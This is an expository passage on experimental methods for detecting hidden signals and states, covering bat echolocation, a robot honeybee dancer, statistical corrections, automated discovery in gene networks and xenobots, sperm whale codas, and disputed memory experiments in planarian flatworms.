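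For the receiver test, Galambos recorded the voltage a bat's inner ear produces in response to sound. The ear responded most strongly between 30 and 50 kilohertz and continued to respond up to 98, while people rarely hear anything above 20. In *Robert Galambos*, he recalls that the engineer who built his amplifier was asked for an upper limit of 20 kilohertz and doubled it to be safe, but 40 was still too low for bats. Researchers have since supplied the signal themselves, training bats to identify virtual objects from artificial echoes.

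Spallanzani and Jurine could trace the channel to the ear by elimination, which requires only a way to block hearing. Investigators could not record what the ear received until they had Pierce's detector. In the 1940s, the Dutch biologist Sven Dijkgraaf heard faint ticks as bats flew past and worked out, without ultrasonic equipment, that they use echoes, but he could not record the ultrasound itself. If blocking part of an unfamiliar system disrupts its behaviour and no instrument detects a signal there, the investigator has a reason to try instruments with a different range.

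### Why blocking can mislead

Flieger and Schnitzler (1973), in *Ortungsleistungen der Fledermaus Rhinolophus ferrumequinum bei ein- und beidseitiger Ohrverstopfung*, repeated the ear-plugging experiment with greater horseshoe bats and measured the plugs' effect. They glued small plastic tubes into the bats' ears, filled them with foam and sealed them with a layer of glue. The bats then flew through nylon strings 15 centimetres apart. A bat flying straight ahead with its wings folded would get through 33–50% of the time by chance.

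| Ears | Reduction in echo strength (decibels) | Flights without touching a string |
|---|---|---|
| Open tubes in both | Almost none | 83.2% |
| One lightly plugged | 15–25 | 54.6% |
| Both lightly plugged | 15–25 | 76.6% |
| One tightly plugged | 55–60 | 35.5% |
| Both tightly plugged | 55–60 | 41.7% |

Bats with no tubes got through 84.6% of the time, so the tubes did no harm. Lightly plugging one ear reduced the bats' success much more than lightly plugging both. Flieger and Schnitzler concluded that the bats locate a string by comparing how loud its echo is in each ear. Plugging one ear distorts this comparison, while plugging both about equally leaves it intact. An investigator who had plugged only the left ear might have wrongly concluded that the left ear alone carries the string's position.

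The tightly plugged bats were also reluctant to fly, and the researchers often had to force them. Poor performance when a signal is blocked can reflect low motivation as well as missing information.

Blocking a signal can also stop a behaviour by removing something that all behaviour needs. Cutting a radio's power cord silences it, even though the cord doesn't carry the programme. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a similar difficulty in interpreting the effects of disabling a chip's transistors one at a time. The investigator can check whether unrelated behaviour survives the block, and whether the lost behaviour returns when she removes it. A better test is to keep the block in place and artificially recreate the signal downstream of it. If the behaviour returns and varies with the value she supplies, she has much stronger evidence that the block had removed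 a message.

She can also interfere with the signal without touching the animal. Grinnell describes how Griffin and colleagues filled a flight room with loud noise at the frequencies that bats use. Bats of a species with quiet calls then avoided wires thinner than 0.54 millimetres no better than chance, and had some trouble with wires up to about twice as thick. The bats wore no ear plugs, so plugs could not explain the result, but noise that loud might have distressed them in other ways.

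### Playback and the robot bee

*Playback* means sending a recorded or imitated signal back to a system to test whether the system responds to it. It combines writing with the receiver test and is especially useful when researchers think they have decoded a signal but may have found a pattern that matters only to them.

Honeybees are a good subject because researchers can already read their signal. A forager that has found food performs a waggle dance on the comb, in which she runs forward while shaking her body from side to side and then circles back. The direction of the run relative to gravity indicates the direction of the food relative to the sun, and a longer run means the food is farther away. The bees following her in the dark hive might detect the dance through touch, air currents, vibrations in the comb, electric fields or scent.

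In 1992, Michelsen and colleagues reported that bees searched more often near a place indicated by a mechanical dancer. But the test sites carried an odour, and the team did not report bees following the dancer or track their flights. Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, tried to address these problems. Their robot moved a bee-sized piece of sponge wrapped in plastic, with a vibrating wing and a tube that supplied drops of sugar water. They kept the replicas in the hive for days beforehand to pick up its scent. They trained bees to visit two feeders, removed the feeders, and had the robot's dance indicate a site where the bees had not recently been fed.

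Bees followed the robot on 8 of 13 days, in 80 episodes. In episodes of at least three waggle runs, they followed it for 7.2 runs on average, compared with 5.5 for live dancers. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that bees followed the robot for longer partly because it drew smaller crowds, so followers had less competition for a good position. The followers' movements closely resembled those of bees following a real dance.

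The evidence that bees understood the dance is weaker, since radar tracked only eight flights by four bees. One bee knew only the first feeder. After following 31 runs pointing to the second, she flew to the second site and then looped back to the first. Another followed 47 runs pointing to a place where there had never been a feeder. She set off in a direction roughly midway between that place and a familiar feeder 30 degrees away, then veered towards the familiar one. A third bee knew both feeders and twice flew to whichever one the robot indicated. Choosing between them at random, she would have had a one in four chance of matching the robot both times. The other four flights were by bees that had not followed the robot closely, and they went to a feeder they already knew.

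The first bee's flight is the best evidence, because she had no experience of the place she visited. The researchers changed only the angle of the dance when they changed the target, so a general attraction to sugar or hive scent could not explain her direction. But one flight could be luck, and the bees chose whether to follow, so followers may have differed from the others in ways that affected where they flew. Landgraf and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal in number, but still conclude that the robot transmitted directional information. They presented movement, wing vibration, scent and sugar together, so the experiment does not show how the followers detected the angle. To find out, they would need to remove one cue at a time.

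An imitation may fail even when the channel is right. UC San Diego's *Bee Dancing Is Better with the Right Audience* describes 2026 research showing that live dancers are influenced by the bees around them. A robot repeating a fixed pattern doesn't respond to its audience in this way. Researchers who examine only a single signal may also underestimate what the receivers can learn. Wang (2025) found that recruited bees search more precisely than the scatter of individual waggle runs would suggest. Averaging over eight runs would explain their precision, and would reduce the scatter by a factor of nearly three if the errors in the runs were independent.

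### Testing many channels at once

Now suppose the investigator records 20 signals and compares trained with untrained worms on each. She counts a difference as a hit if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. If all 20 signals are silent, meaning that none carries anything about the training, each still has a 5% chance of a false hit. If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one is:

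1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

She therefore has a 64% chance of finding a channel that isn't there. If she tests each signal in five separate time windows, she runs 100 tests, and the chance rises above 99%.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each signal has to pass at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false hit back to just under 5%. But real signals also fail more often. A signal strong enough to pass the 5% threshold in 80% of experiments would pass the stricter one in only about 41%.

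Alternatively, she could keep the 5% threshold and test any hits again in new worms. A signal that doesn't carry the state has a 0.25% chance of passing both tests, the same as under the correction, while the real signal now has a 64% chance. Doubling the number of worms in the original experiment and using the strict threshold would raise that to about 83%. But she would then have to record all 20 signals from every worm, and anything odd about that batch or her equipment could affect all the results. The retest needs new worms because repeated recordings from the same animal mostly show what that animal is like. In the robot bee study, for example, most of the followers were unmarked, so nobody knows how many bees accounted for the 80 episodes.

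These calculations assume that a 5% threshold produces false hits 5% of the time. The true rate could be higher, for instance if she always records from the trained worms in the morning and the electrode drifts during the day. If it were 15%, the chance of at least one false hit among 20 independent signals would be 96%, and recording new worms on the same schedule would repeat the mistake.

A sham control measures the *false-call rate*, the share of cases with nothing to detect that a test marks as positive. She could put a second group of worms through the whole training schedule without the lamp, also record from them in the mornings, and compare them with the untrained worms. If the sham worms show the same difference in voltage as the trained ones, she cannot attribute it to a memory of the lamp. Shuffling the labels on her existing data would show how often a hit occurs by chance, but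 it would not reveal the drift, because shuffling breaks the link between training and time of day. Tests for awareness in unresponsive patients can also produce false positives, so they need the same safeguard.

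## How automated experiments search for variables nobody listed

The tests for whether a signal carries a state all start with a signal somebody has already chosen, such as a flatworm's voltage, so they can miss a variable nobody listed. Recording as much as possible and searching the data by computer may not identify that variable, because several sets of hidden variables can often explain the same recording equally well. A longer recording doesn't necessarily help to choose between them. Researchers have therefore started to automate the choice of experiments as well as the analysis.

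### Why a recording can be ambiguous

In a hypothetical flatworm, hunger (h) and alarm (a) vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. One electrode picks up only hunger and another only alarm. The investigator doesn't know this, and wants to identify the two causes from the two columns of numbers she has recorded.

Hunger and alarm would explain the numbers, but so would another pair:

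u = (a + h) / √2

v = (a − h) / √2

These also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They are uncorrelated, because h's contribution to their covariance cancels a's, and for Gaussian variables like these that makes them independent. She could therefore conclude that the causes are u and v, and that each electrode picks up a mixture of the two. If she plots one electrode's readings against the other's, she gets a round cloud of points, and u and v are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same at any rotation, so infinitely many pairs of causes would fit, and more data would not narrow them down.

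The ambiguity arises partly because hunger and alarm each follow a bell curve. If each were equally likely to take any value between two limits, the cloud would be a square, and its edges would show the directions of the axes. Independent component analysis, a standard technique, uses this kind of clue, but it assumes that each sensor records a weighted sum of the causes. If the sensors combine the causes in an arbitrary nonlinear way, the ambiguity returns.

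A perturbation can distinguish between the two pairs of causes. If feeding the worm lowers h by one unit and leaves a unchanged, the first electrode's average reading falls by 1 and the second's stays the same. For u and v to be the real causes, feeding would have to lower u by 0.71 and raise v by 0.71. An investigator who knows that feeding changes only one cause can therefore reject u and v, along with every other rotation except quarter turns, which only swap the two causes or reverse their signs.

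The argument holds only if feeding changes a single cause. If a meal reduced the worm's alarm as much as its hunger, both readings would fall by the same amount. A change in u alone would look the same, so the investigator would treat a blend of hunger and alarm as a basic variable.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, for hidden causes that may influence one another when all the relationships are linear. One intervention on each hidden cause is enough to identify them all. If even one cause goes without an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. The flatworm needed only one intervention because the investigator already knew it had two independent causes. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear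 Mixing* that interventions can also identify Gaussian causes when the sensors mix them nonlinearly. The investigator doesn't have to know which cause each intervention changed, but each intervention must act on a single cause.

Real cells present the same difficulty on a larger scale. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell gene measurements, notes that models of even a handful of genes may have no unique solution, while the networks that form neurons in the embryonic spinal cord may involve hundreds of interactions. Nobody can perturb everything in such a network, so researchers have to choose which interventions to try. According to *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), the University of Vermont computer scientist Josh Bongard has suggested generating many possible interventions by a process modelled on evolution and keeping those for which competing hypotheses make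 the most easily distinguished predictions.

### Trying every combination of roles

If a system is small enough, a computer can try every possibility. Michael Levin, Surama Biswas and their colleagues have done this with gene regulatory networks, using Pavlov's experiments with dogs as the template. Food makes a dog salivate and a bell does not, but after hearing the bell along with the food, the dog salivates at the bell alone. It isn't obvious which genes in a network would correspond to the food, the bell and the saliva, so the program tries every gene in every role.

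Levin and Biswas's first networks were Boolean, meaning each gene is either on or off. In their patent application, *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks* (2022), they report associative memory, the kind Pavlov's dogs showed, in 2 of 35 networks. One of the two is a model of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. In that model, switching on the gene WEE1 activates PP2A, but switching on TPX2 doesn't at first. After the program has switched on both genes together, TPX2 alone can activate PP2A.

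Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, moved to more realistic models, in which the level of each gene, protein or other molecule varies continuously. They took 35 published models from a public database. The program tries every way of choosing three nodes as the stimulus, neutral cue and response. It first checks that the stimulus affects the response and that the neutral cue does not. A node counts as affecting the response if it at least doubles or halves the response's average level. If a combination passes both checks, the program tests it for five kinds of memory.

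| Kind of memory | What the program stimulates | What counts as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-based | The stimulus | The response stays changed after stimulation stops |
| Pairing | The stimulus and the cue together | The response stays changed after stimulation stops |
| Transfer | The stimulus | The cue now affects the response |
| Associative | The stimulus and the cue together | The cue now affects the response |
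| Consolidation | The stimulus and the cue together | The cue affects the response only after a rest |

The search found some kind of memory in 31 of the 35 networks, and 3 of the other 4 had fewer than four nodes. Thirty networks showed stimulus-based memory, which is weak evidence of learning because a light switch also stays on after you take your finger away. Biswas and Clawson's team compare this kind of memory to a latch and suggest that feedback loops may explain some of the simpler cases. Associative memory is better evidence, particularly where the program has ruled out transfer memory in the same three nodes, because the network learned nothing from the pairing if the stimulus alone makes the cue effective.

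All of these results come from simulations. Biswas and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since a network modelled in isolation may behave differently inside a cell. They also used strong stimuli, normally holding a node at 100 times its highest usual level or a hundredth of its lowest. When they reduced the strength to 10 or 50 times, about half of the models kept the same number of memories. Adding random noise increased the amount of memory by 20% on average.

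To see whether any network would do as well, they generated 500 random networks with wiring statistics similar to those of the biological networks and ten nodes each, the biological average. Most kinds of memory were rarer in the random networks, which suggests that memory is not a by-product of having many connected parts. But the two groups differ in more than their history, because the random networks follow a simple equation for gene regulation, while the published models use equations for specific chemical reactions. Several of the published models also describe biological clocks, which biologists probably chose to model because they behave in interesting ways.

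Levin and Biswas found more memory in vertebrate networks than in invertebrate ones when they used Boolean models, but Biswas and colleagues found it spread evenly across the living world when they used continuous models. Either pattern could reflect which networks biologists have modelled and how, so neither is a good guide to which organism to study first.

When the program trained a simulated network on one association and then another, every network tested lost both. This matters for experiments on real cells because a cell, unlike a simulated network, can't start afresh for each test. Trying one combination of roles after another could therefore erase the memories that the investigator is looking for. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, proposes such erasure as a possible treatment and presents a method for finding stimuli that selectively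 erase a simulated network's memories while leaving its connections in place.

Exhaustive search also quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. A network of n nodes has n(n − 1)(n − 2) ways to fill the three roles, which is 6 for three nodes, 720 for ten and 970,200 for a hundred. Counting each of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in a human cell as a node would give about eight trillion, and varying the strength or timing of the stimuli would add more.

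### Searching by curiosity

Random sampling, the obvious alternative, works badly when many different interventions have the same result. If 99% of starting conditions lead a network to the same final state, about 99% of the trials in a random search will just reproduce that state.

Curiosity-driven search tries to spread its effort over outcomes instead. Etcheverry and colleagues, in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, applied it to 30 simulated biological networks. An intervention consisted of setting the starting level of every node. The outcome was the pair of levels at which two chosen nodes settled, which the program could plot as a point on a map. It began with some random interventions and then repeated four steps:

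1. Pick a target point on the map of outcomes.
2. Use the results so far to choose starting levels that might lead there.
3. Run the network and see where it actually ends up.
4. Add the result to the record, whether or not it hit the target.

If the program aims at an empty part of the map and lands somewhere else that is new, the miss is still useful because it reveals a new outcome and provides a better starting point for the next attempt.

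Different choices of the two nodes gave 432 systems to explore. On average, curiosity search had covered more of the map after 290 experiments than random search had after 900. In one ten-node model of a signalling pathway, most of the random search experiments used starting levels that drove a protein called ERK almost to zero. Random search missed three regions that curiosity search found, one of which had the high ERK and low RKIP levels that researchers often link to tumours. In some other systems, where different starting levels tended to produce different results, the two methods did equally well.

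Curiosity search had a much larger advantage in a second task, designing gene circuits whose activity keeps rising and falling. Here the program could change how the genes regulated one another as well as their starting levels. In 5,000 trials, random search found 42 oscillating circuits and curiosity search found 1,167. Two methods that worked directly towards a specified rhythm did worse than both. An evolutionary algorithm found one oscillator, and gradient descent, which repeatedly makes whatever small change most improves the result, found none. Both methods got stuck on circuits with the right average level but no rhythm. Gradient descent became useful when it started from a nearly correct circuit that curiosity search had found.

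Etcheverry and colleagues also tested how reliably the networks, when disturbed, still reached the states the search had found. They added noise, pushed a network off course partway through a run, or put up a "wall" that blocked its usual path. Some networks took long, looping routes and still reached the same end point. The paper calls such end points "goals", in a limited sense that doesn't imply purpose. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push would pass the simplest of these tests, so the networks that get round walls are more interesting.

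The program looks for variety only in the measurements its designers chose. In the first task, these were the values at which two nodes settled, so two runs that differed only in a third node would have counted as the same result. To look for oscillators, the researchers had to suspect that rhythm mattered and measure the frequencies in the network's activity instead.

Even so, a search like this can lead people to a variable they had left out. In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*, Grizou and colleagues (2020) gave a similar algorithm control of a robot that mixes oils, drops them into water and films how the droplets move. The algorithm found about ten times as much variety in the droplets' behaviour as a random search with the same budget. The experiments also revealed that some droplets respond suddenly to slight changes in temperature. The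 robot varied the recipe, not the temperature, so the chemists had to notice the effect and investigate it themselves.

### A robot that experiments on frog cells

Levin, Bongard and the biologist Douglas Blackiston have built a robot to run this kind of search on living tissue. They call it MomBot because it makes biobots, small moving structures built from cells. It experiments on xenobots, clusters of frog cells that swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surface. Natural selection never shaped frog cells to live as xenobots, so evolutionary history gives researchers little help in guessing what xenobots can do or which signals they respond to.

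In *Unconventional Embodiments*, Levin describes MomBot as working in a loop. Its software generates a hypothesis about which stimuli would make the cells build a particular form. The robot applies those stimuli, observes the xenobots that develop and revises the hypothesis. It can use chemicals, vibration and electrical stimulation, and an electrical sensor in its tip detects whether it is holding a cell. Vibration is a reasonable choice because xenobots respond to sound. Several software modules generate candidate experiments at once, and the system tries to carry out the one with the highest expected information gain.

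That rule overlaps with Bongard's idea of looking for experiments where hypotheses predict different results. Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses about what controls a xenobot's shape. If a certain chemical has a 90% chance of producing a sphere under both, applying it wouldn't help the robot choose between them. If the chance is 90% under one and 10% under the other, either result would make one hypothesis nine times as likely as the other.

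The rule also helps a program avoid studying random variation indefinitely, which could happen if it searched for novelty. Some clusters of cells, for example, may take a slightly different shape every time by chance, so they keep producing unfamiliar outcomes. A program that chooses experiments for information about its hypotheses should move on once the results show that the variation is random. But it can only distinguish between the hypotheses it has, so it can still go wrong if none of them is true.

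Levin presented MomBot, the robot described in *The Embodied Mind of a New Robot Scientist*, in a closing keynote at the 2025 ALIFE conference on artificial life in Japan. So far the group has presented only the design, and no results showing whether the robot finds anything that a human experimenter or a random search would miss. The obvious trial would give MomBot and a random search the same number of xenobots and the same stimuli, then test each one's discoveries on fresh cells. It would also need sham controls, because picking up and dropping cells may itself change what they build.

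### Finding variables in recordings

Some systems are too large, too remote or too well protected to perturb freely. Programs can still search recordings of them for variables, but relying on recordings makes the results ambiguous.

Chen and colleagues (2022) tried this with video in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*. They trained a neural network to predict the next frames of a film while forcing all the information it used through a narrow layer. They then estimated how many independent numbers varied in that layer, and trained a second network to compress the description to that many numbers. They gave the program no physics and no list of candidate variables.

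One of the films showed a double pendulum, a rod swinging from the end of another rod. Its state consists of four numbers, the angle and rotation speed of each rod. The program estimated the number of variables at 4.7, which is close for a method that started with only pixels. The researchers found that two of the program's variables corresponded loosely to the angles of the rods. They compared the other two with speeds, energies and combinations of these, but couldn't identify them.

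When the program was run again, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different. This can happen because, as the rotation example shows, any set of numbers that specifies the pendulum's state will predict the next frame, including blends of angle and speed that no physicist would choose. A network can also stretch or bend its variables. The count is therefore more trustworthy than the individual variables, and it can be useful on its own. The program found 8 variables in a film of a lava lamp and 24 in a film of a fire. If an investigator has been describing a system with three variables and the program consistently finds eight, she has good reason to look for more.

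Even the number of variables describes the film, not necessarily the system. If a cloud passes over the laboratory during filming, brightness is counted as a variable. A sealed box with a plain exterior would seem to have no variables, even if its interior were complicated.

Sperm whales are a harder case, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. They communicate in codas, short bursts of clicks that researchers have traditionally sorted by the number and timing of the clicks. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a neural network, the generator, to imitate codas. A second part of the system assessed whether each imitation sounded real. A third was trained to recover, from the sound alone, a code given to the generator as input. To succeed, the generator had to vary features of the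 sound consistently with the code.

The researchers then set individual code variables to values far outside the range used in training and measured what changed in the output. Extreme values exaggerate whatever a variable controls, which makes the effect easier to detect. The method picked out the number of clicks and the regularity of their timing, both of which whale researchers already considered important. It was not given these features in advance, so recovering them is a useful check on the method. It also picked out acoustic properties that researchers had mostly ignored, including the average frequency of the clicks.

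Beguš and colleagues followed this up by examining the frequencies in recordings of real whales. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025), they describe two recurring patterns, which they compare to the vowels *a* and *i*, and other codas whose frequencies slide up or down as in a diphthong. The network had led them to a property they could measure without it. This is probably the best use of such a program, since the new variable no longer depends on how one network happened to organise its code.

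But the first study perturbed only the network, not whales, so it shows how the generator's variables change its imitations but not whether whales listen for the same features. A pattern in the frequencies could also come from the whale's size, its depth or the angle between its head and the microphone. Researchers can rule out some of these by comparing codas from the same animal under different conditions. To find out whether the pattern means anything to whales, they would need to play them codas that differ only in frequency.

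There is already some evidence that whales perceive a different feature, the gradual change in length from one coda to the next. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that whales gradually lengthen or shorten successive codas, and that whales calling together match one another's changes, which they could hardly do without perceiving them. The researchers found this pattern by plotting the codas in the order the whales exchanged them. A program that treats each coda as a separate example cannot discover it.

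### What the search cannot reach

Each of these programs can discover only what its inputs and sensors allow. The gene-network search tries every node in a model, but not the molecules that the modeller left out. MomBot's three kinds of stimuli don't include light, and if its camera records only shape and movement, it can't distinguish two xenobots that differ only in chemistry. But each added stimulus multiplies the number of combinations, and each added sensor creates another opportunity for a chance result, so any finding has to pass a test on new subjects.

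An investigator can get some warning that a variable is missing by repeating an experiment. If she gives ten xenobots the same treatment and their responses differ by more than her measurement error, something outside her list is affecting them. It may be the temperature of the room, as with the oil droplets, the age of the cells, or a memory of an earlier treatment. She can record what else differed between runs and deliberately vary the most likely cause. Even if the results agree, a variable may be missing, because it may have stayed constant throughout.

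## Behaviour: training, choice and the problem of silent subjects

An investigator with an incomplete list of variables can still learn something from how the whole system behaves. If a flatworm behaves differently in a dish where it has eaten before, something in the worm has kept a record of the dish, even if she has no instrument that could detect it. She can film the worm without a theory of how it works inside. She can also put information into the worm by training it, as people train pigeons.

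Behaviour also shows how internal signals combine. One signal may draw a worm towards food while another drives it away from light. Recordings of both might not show which is stronger, but watching whether the worm crosses the light to reach the food does. However, different inner states can produce the same movement, and some systems, such as language models, can imitate the outward signs of a state. A system that can't move or speak gives no behavioural evidence.

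### What each kind of test can establish

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated harmless stimulus. Suppose a worm contracts when a shadow passes over it, but stops after twenty shadows. It may have kept a record of the shadows, its muscles may be tired, or its eyes may have adapted. The investigator can check by touching the worm and then passing the shadow again. If the worm contracts at the touch, its muscles still work. If it then contracts at the shadow, its eyes still work too, and it probably stopped responding earlier because of a record of past shadows. That record could be very simple, such as a chemical that builds up with each shadow and slowly drains away.

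In a test of *associative learning*, the kind Pavlov found in dogs, a light comes on just before a mild shock, and the worm may eventually contract at the light alone. The main rival explanation is sensitisation, in which the shocks make the animal jumpy and it contracts at anything. The control group therefore gets the same number of lights and shocks, but never together. Hackenberg's *The Worm that Wouldn't Die* describes such an experiment by José Prados and colleagues at the University of Leicester. Only the worms that received the light just before the shock came to contract at the light. Sensitisation can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same shocks.

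The Leicester team also found evidence of *blocking* in the worm. When an animal already expects a shock after one cue, it learns little about a second cue added alongside the first. An animal that linked any events that happened together would learn about both cues, so blocking suggests that what the worm learns depends on what it already predicts.

A *trade-off test* sets something the animal seeks against something it avoids. In *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria and Its Persistence Through Head Regeneration*, Shomrat and Levin (2013) put liver under a bright blue light, which flatworms normally avoid, so a worm that stayed to eat was tolerating the light for the food. An investigator could find an exchange rate between food and light by varying both and measuring how much liver it takes, at each brightness, to bring a worm into the light half the time.

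An exchange rate would show that the worm's reaction to light is not a fixed reflex, because it depends on what else is available. It wouldn't show that the worm deliberates, since two opposing reflexes that add together would also produce an exchange rate. The rate would also change with hunger. Shomrat and Levin got their clearest results from worms that had last eaten three or four days earlier. They advise other laboratories to adjust the feeding until no more than a third of the worms start eating within the first minute, because a difference in memory couldn't be detected if every worm rushed to the liver.

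Training can also change an innate preference. In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* (Samuel, Hakes and colleagues, 2026), untrained flatworms in a dish with one rough half and one smooth half spent an average of 1,026 seconds of a 30-minute test on the rough half and 774 on the smooth. Worms then received sugar solution on a smooth surface for 30 minutes a day over 12 days, and plain water on a rough one. After this training, they spent 607 seconds on the rough half and 1,193 on the smooth. An earlier schedule, which moved worms between sugar and water every 24 hours, had failed to change their preference. A poorly timed schedule can therefore produce a false negative even when the reward is effective.

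### The dispute over flatworm learning

Learning in planarians, the flatworms in all these experiments, has been controversial since 1955, when James McConnell and Robert Thompson reported that the worms could learn to associate light with shock. A later review counted 36 successes with light and shock and 7 published failures. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) repeated the version of the experiment with the strictest controls, which Allan Jacobson had developed in the 1960s. Twelve worms each went through 125 trials, in blocks of 25, in which a light came on for three seconds with a shock in the last second. Another 12 worms received lights and shocks separately.

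Jacobson's trained worms had made about 1.4 more contractions in response to the light with each successive block. In the new experiment, the number of contractions did not rise. Kelso and colleagues also tried a recent protocol adapted from work on rodents, ultraviolet light in place of the light or the shock, a second species, and worms from the Michigan river where McConnell probably collected his. None of these worms learned either.

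They suggest that the worms have changed since the 1960s or that the old protocols depended on an unrecorded detail. They don't conclude that planarians can't learn, and they didn't test the species that Prados used. They also found a weakness in how people had measured the learning. Two people watched the footage and marked whether the worm contracted in each trial, and they agreed on 91.9% of trials. But contractions were rare, so two people who answered "no" almost every time without watching would also agree on most trials. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the scoring was reliable.

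Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of trials on which the two scorers agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each said "yes" equally often but on randomly chosen trials. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here P_e was about 88.2%, so agreement could have exceeded chance by up to 11.8 percentage points. It exceeded chance by 3.7, which gives a κ of 0.31. Of the trials on which at least one scorer saw a contraction, both saw it on only 22%.

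The older studies all relied on people scoring worms by eye, and much of the footage no longer exists. Scorers who know which worms were trained could easily see more contractions in those worms. Kelso and colleagues therefore also used a computer to track the worms' shape in the experiment based on the recent protocol, and the tracking showed no sign of learning either.

### Worms that regrew their heads

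In 1959, McConnell reported that when he cut trained planarians in two and let both halves regrow, even the worms that grew from tails remembered the training. A planarian's brain is in its head, so something outside the brain would have had to carry the memory. Some laboratories confirmed the result but others could not, and researchers eventually abandoned the subject.

Shomrat and Levin returned to it with an automated apparatus that tracked 12 worms at once, each in its own chamber. They replaced shocks with a task closer to a worm's ordinary life. For 10 days they fed liver to two groups of worms, one kept in dishes with a laser-roughened floor and the other in smooth dishes. They then put each worm alone into a rough-floored chamber, with a smear of liver in the quarter lit by blue light. A camera recorded how long it took before the worm stayed in that quarter for three minutes in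 a row. A worm that recognised the chamber should spend less time exploring it before eating.

Intact worms passed this test, and also passed it about two weeks after training, which is long enough for this species to grow a new head. The researchers then beheaded other worms a day after their last meal, cutting far enough back to leave no brain. The headless pieces ignored food, even when they moved right past it, until their heads had grown back.

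| Worms | Trained: median minutes to settle | Untrained: median minutes to settle | Trained: settled within 8 minutes | Untrained: settled within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, 4 days after training | 6.64 | 8.34 | 60.4% | 48.0% |
| Intact, 12–15 days after training | 5.01 | 6.99 | 84.2% | 67.1% |
| Regrown head, no retraining | 10.15 | 10.33 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
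| Regrown head, one retraining session | 7.17 | 8.30 | 79.5% | 64.5% |

Without retraining, the worms with new heads showed no memory. Shomrat and Levin then let other regrown worms, both trained and untrained, eat one meal in the rough chamber, and tested them four days later. The worms that had been trained in the chamber before losing their heads were faster than the untrained ones. Psychologists call this *savings*. The animal can't show what it learned before, but it relearns it more quickly than a newcomer would.

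The savings result is much weaker than the result for intact worms. With just over a hundred worms in each group, the difference in median time was a little over a minute. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 2.7% on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Shomrat and Levin justified this choice by citing earlier work on intact worms. A two-tailed test would give about 5.4%, just above the usual 5% threshold, although the difference in the share of worms settling within 8 minutes would be significant on either test. They also tried retraining only after the simpler test had failed, which gave them a second opportunity to find a difference by chance. Hackenberg objects that the task was crude and that the paper reports only group results, so nobody can tell how any individual worm changed.

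In the experiment's favour, a machine did the scoring, and the trained worms did not move faster than the others, so they weren't just more active. But even if the effect is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Some trace outside the brain may have shaped the new brain as it grew. The new brain may instead have started out blank and relearned with help from nerves in the body that training had made more sensitive to rough floors. The nerves in the body might even produce the behaviour without the brain. Shomrat and Levin favour the first explanation because the behaviour seems too complex for the other two, but they could not rule them out. Trained worms would feed sooner under all three, so the investigator would have to look inside the worm to choose between them. Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi (2016), in *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, wrote that the idea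 of memories surviving decapitation "demands additional study".

Samuel and colleagues have since reported a stronger effect. They cut six of their sugar-trained worms in two and let the pieces regrow for a week. The worms that grew from tails preferred the smooth surface without retraining, as did those that grew from heads. However, the experiment did not include untrained worms that were cut and regrew. The nearest comparison was six worms that had received sugar with a dopamine-blocking drug, a treatment that had stopped intact worms from learning the preference. The paper contradicts itself on whether these worms preferred the rough or the smooth surface after regrowing. If they preferred the smooth one, the trained worms' choice would be no evidence of memory.

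The same team also watched pieces of worm immediately after cutting, before any brain could regrow. Pieces from trained worms started on the rough half of the dish, and within 30 minutes 27 of 30 had moved to the smooth half, as expected if they had learned a preference. Pieces from untrained worms started on the smooth half, and 16 of 20 ended up on the rough half. Since most pieces in both groups left the side they started on, the result might reflect a tendency to move away rather than a preference for either surface. Starting both groups on the same side would remove this problem. Memory after beheading in planarians remains possible and has some support. The best test would be an independent repeat of the 2013 experiment that follows each worm before and after cutting.

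### Subjects that cannot answer

A headless tail that ignores food would look the same whether or not it held a memory. A subject may be silent because it lacks the state in question, or because it didn't detect the question, didn't understand it or couldn't produce an answer. During surgery, for example, anaesthetists may give drugs that block the muscles, leaving a conscious patient unable to show awareness. According to *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* (2018), a conservative estimate is that patients are conscious in about 5% of operations without remembering it later.

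Doctors face the same difficulty with patients who have severe brain injuries. Egawa, Ader and Claassen (2024), in *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, explain that the standard diagnoses rest mainly on behaviour. A patient in a coma does not wake or open her eyes. A patient in a vegetative state opens her eyes, sleeps and wakes, but shows no sign of awareness. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows slight, inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following a person with her eyes.

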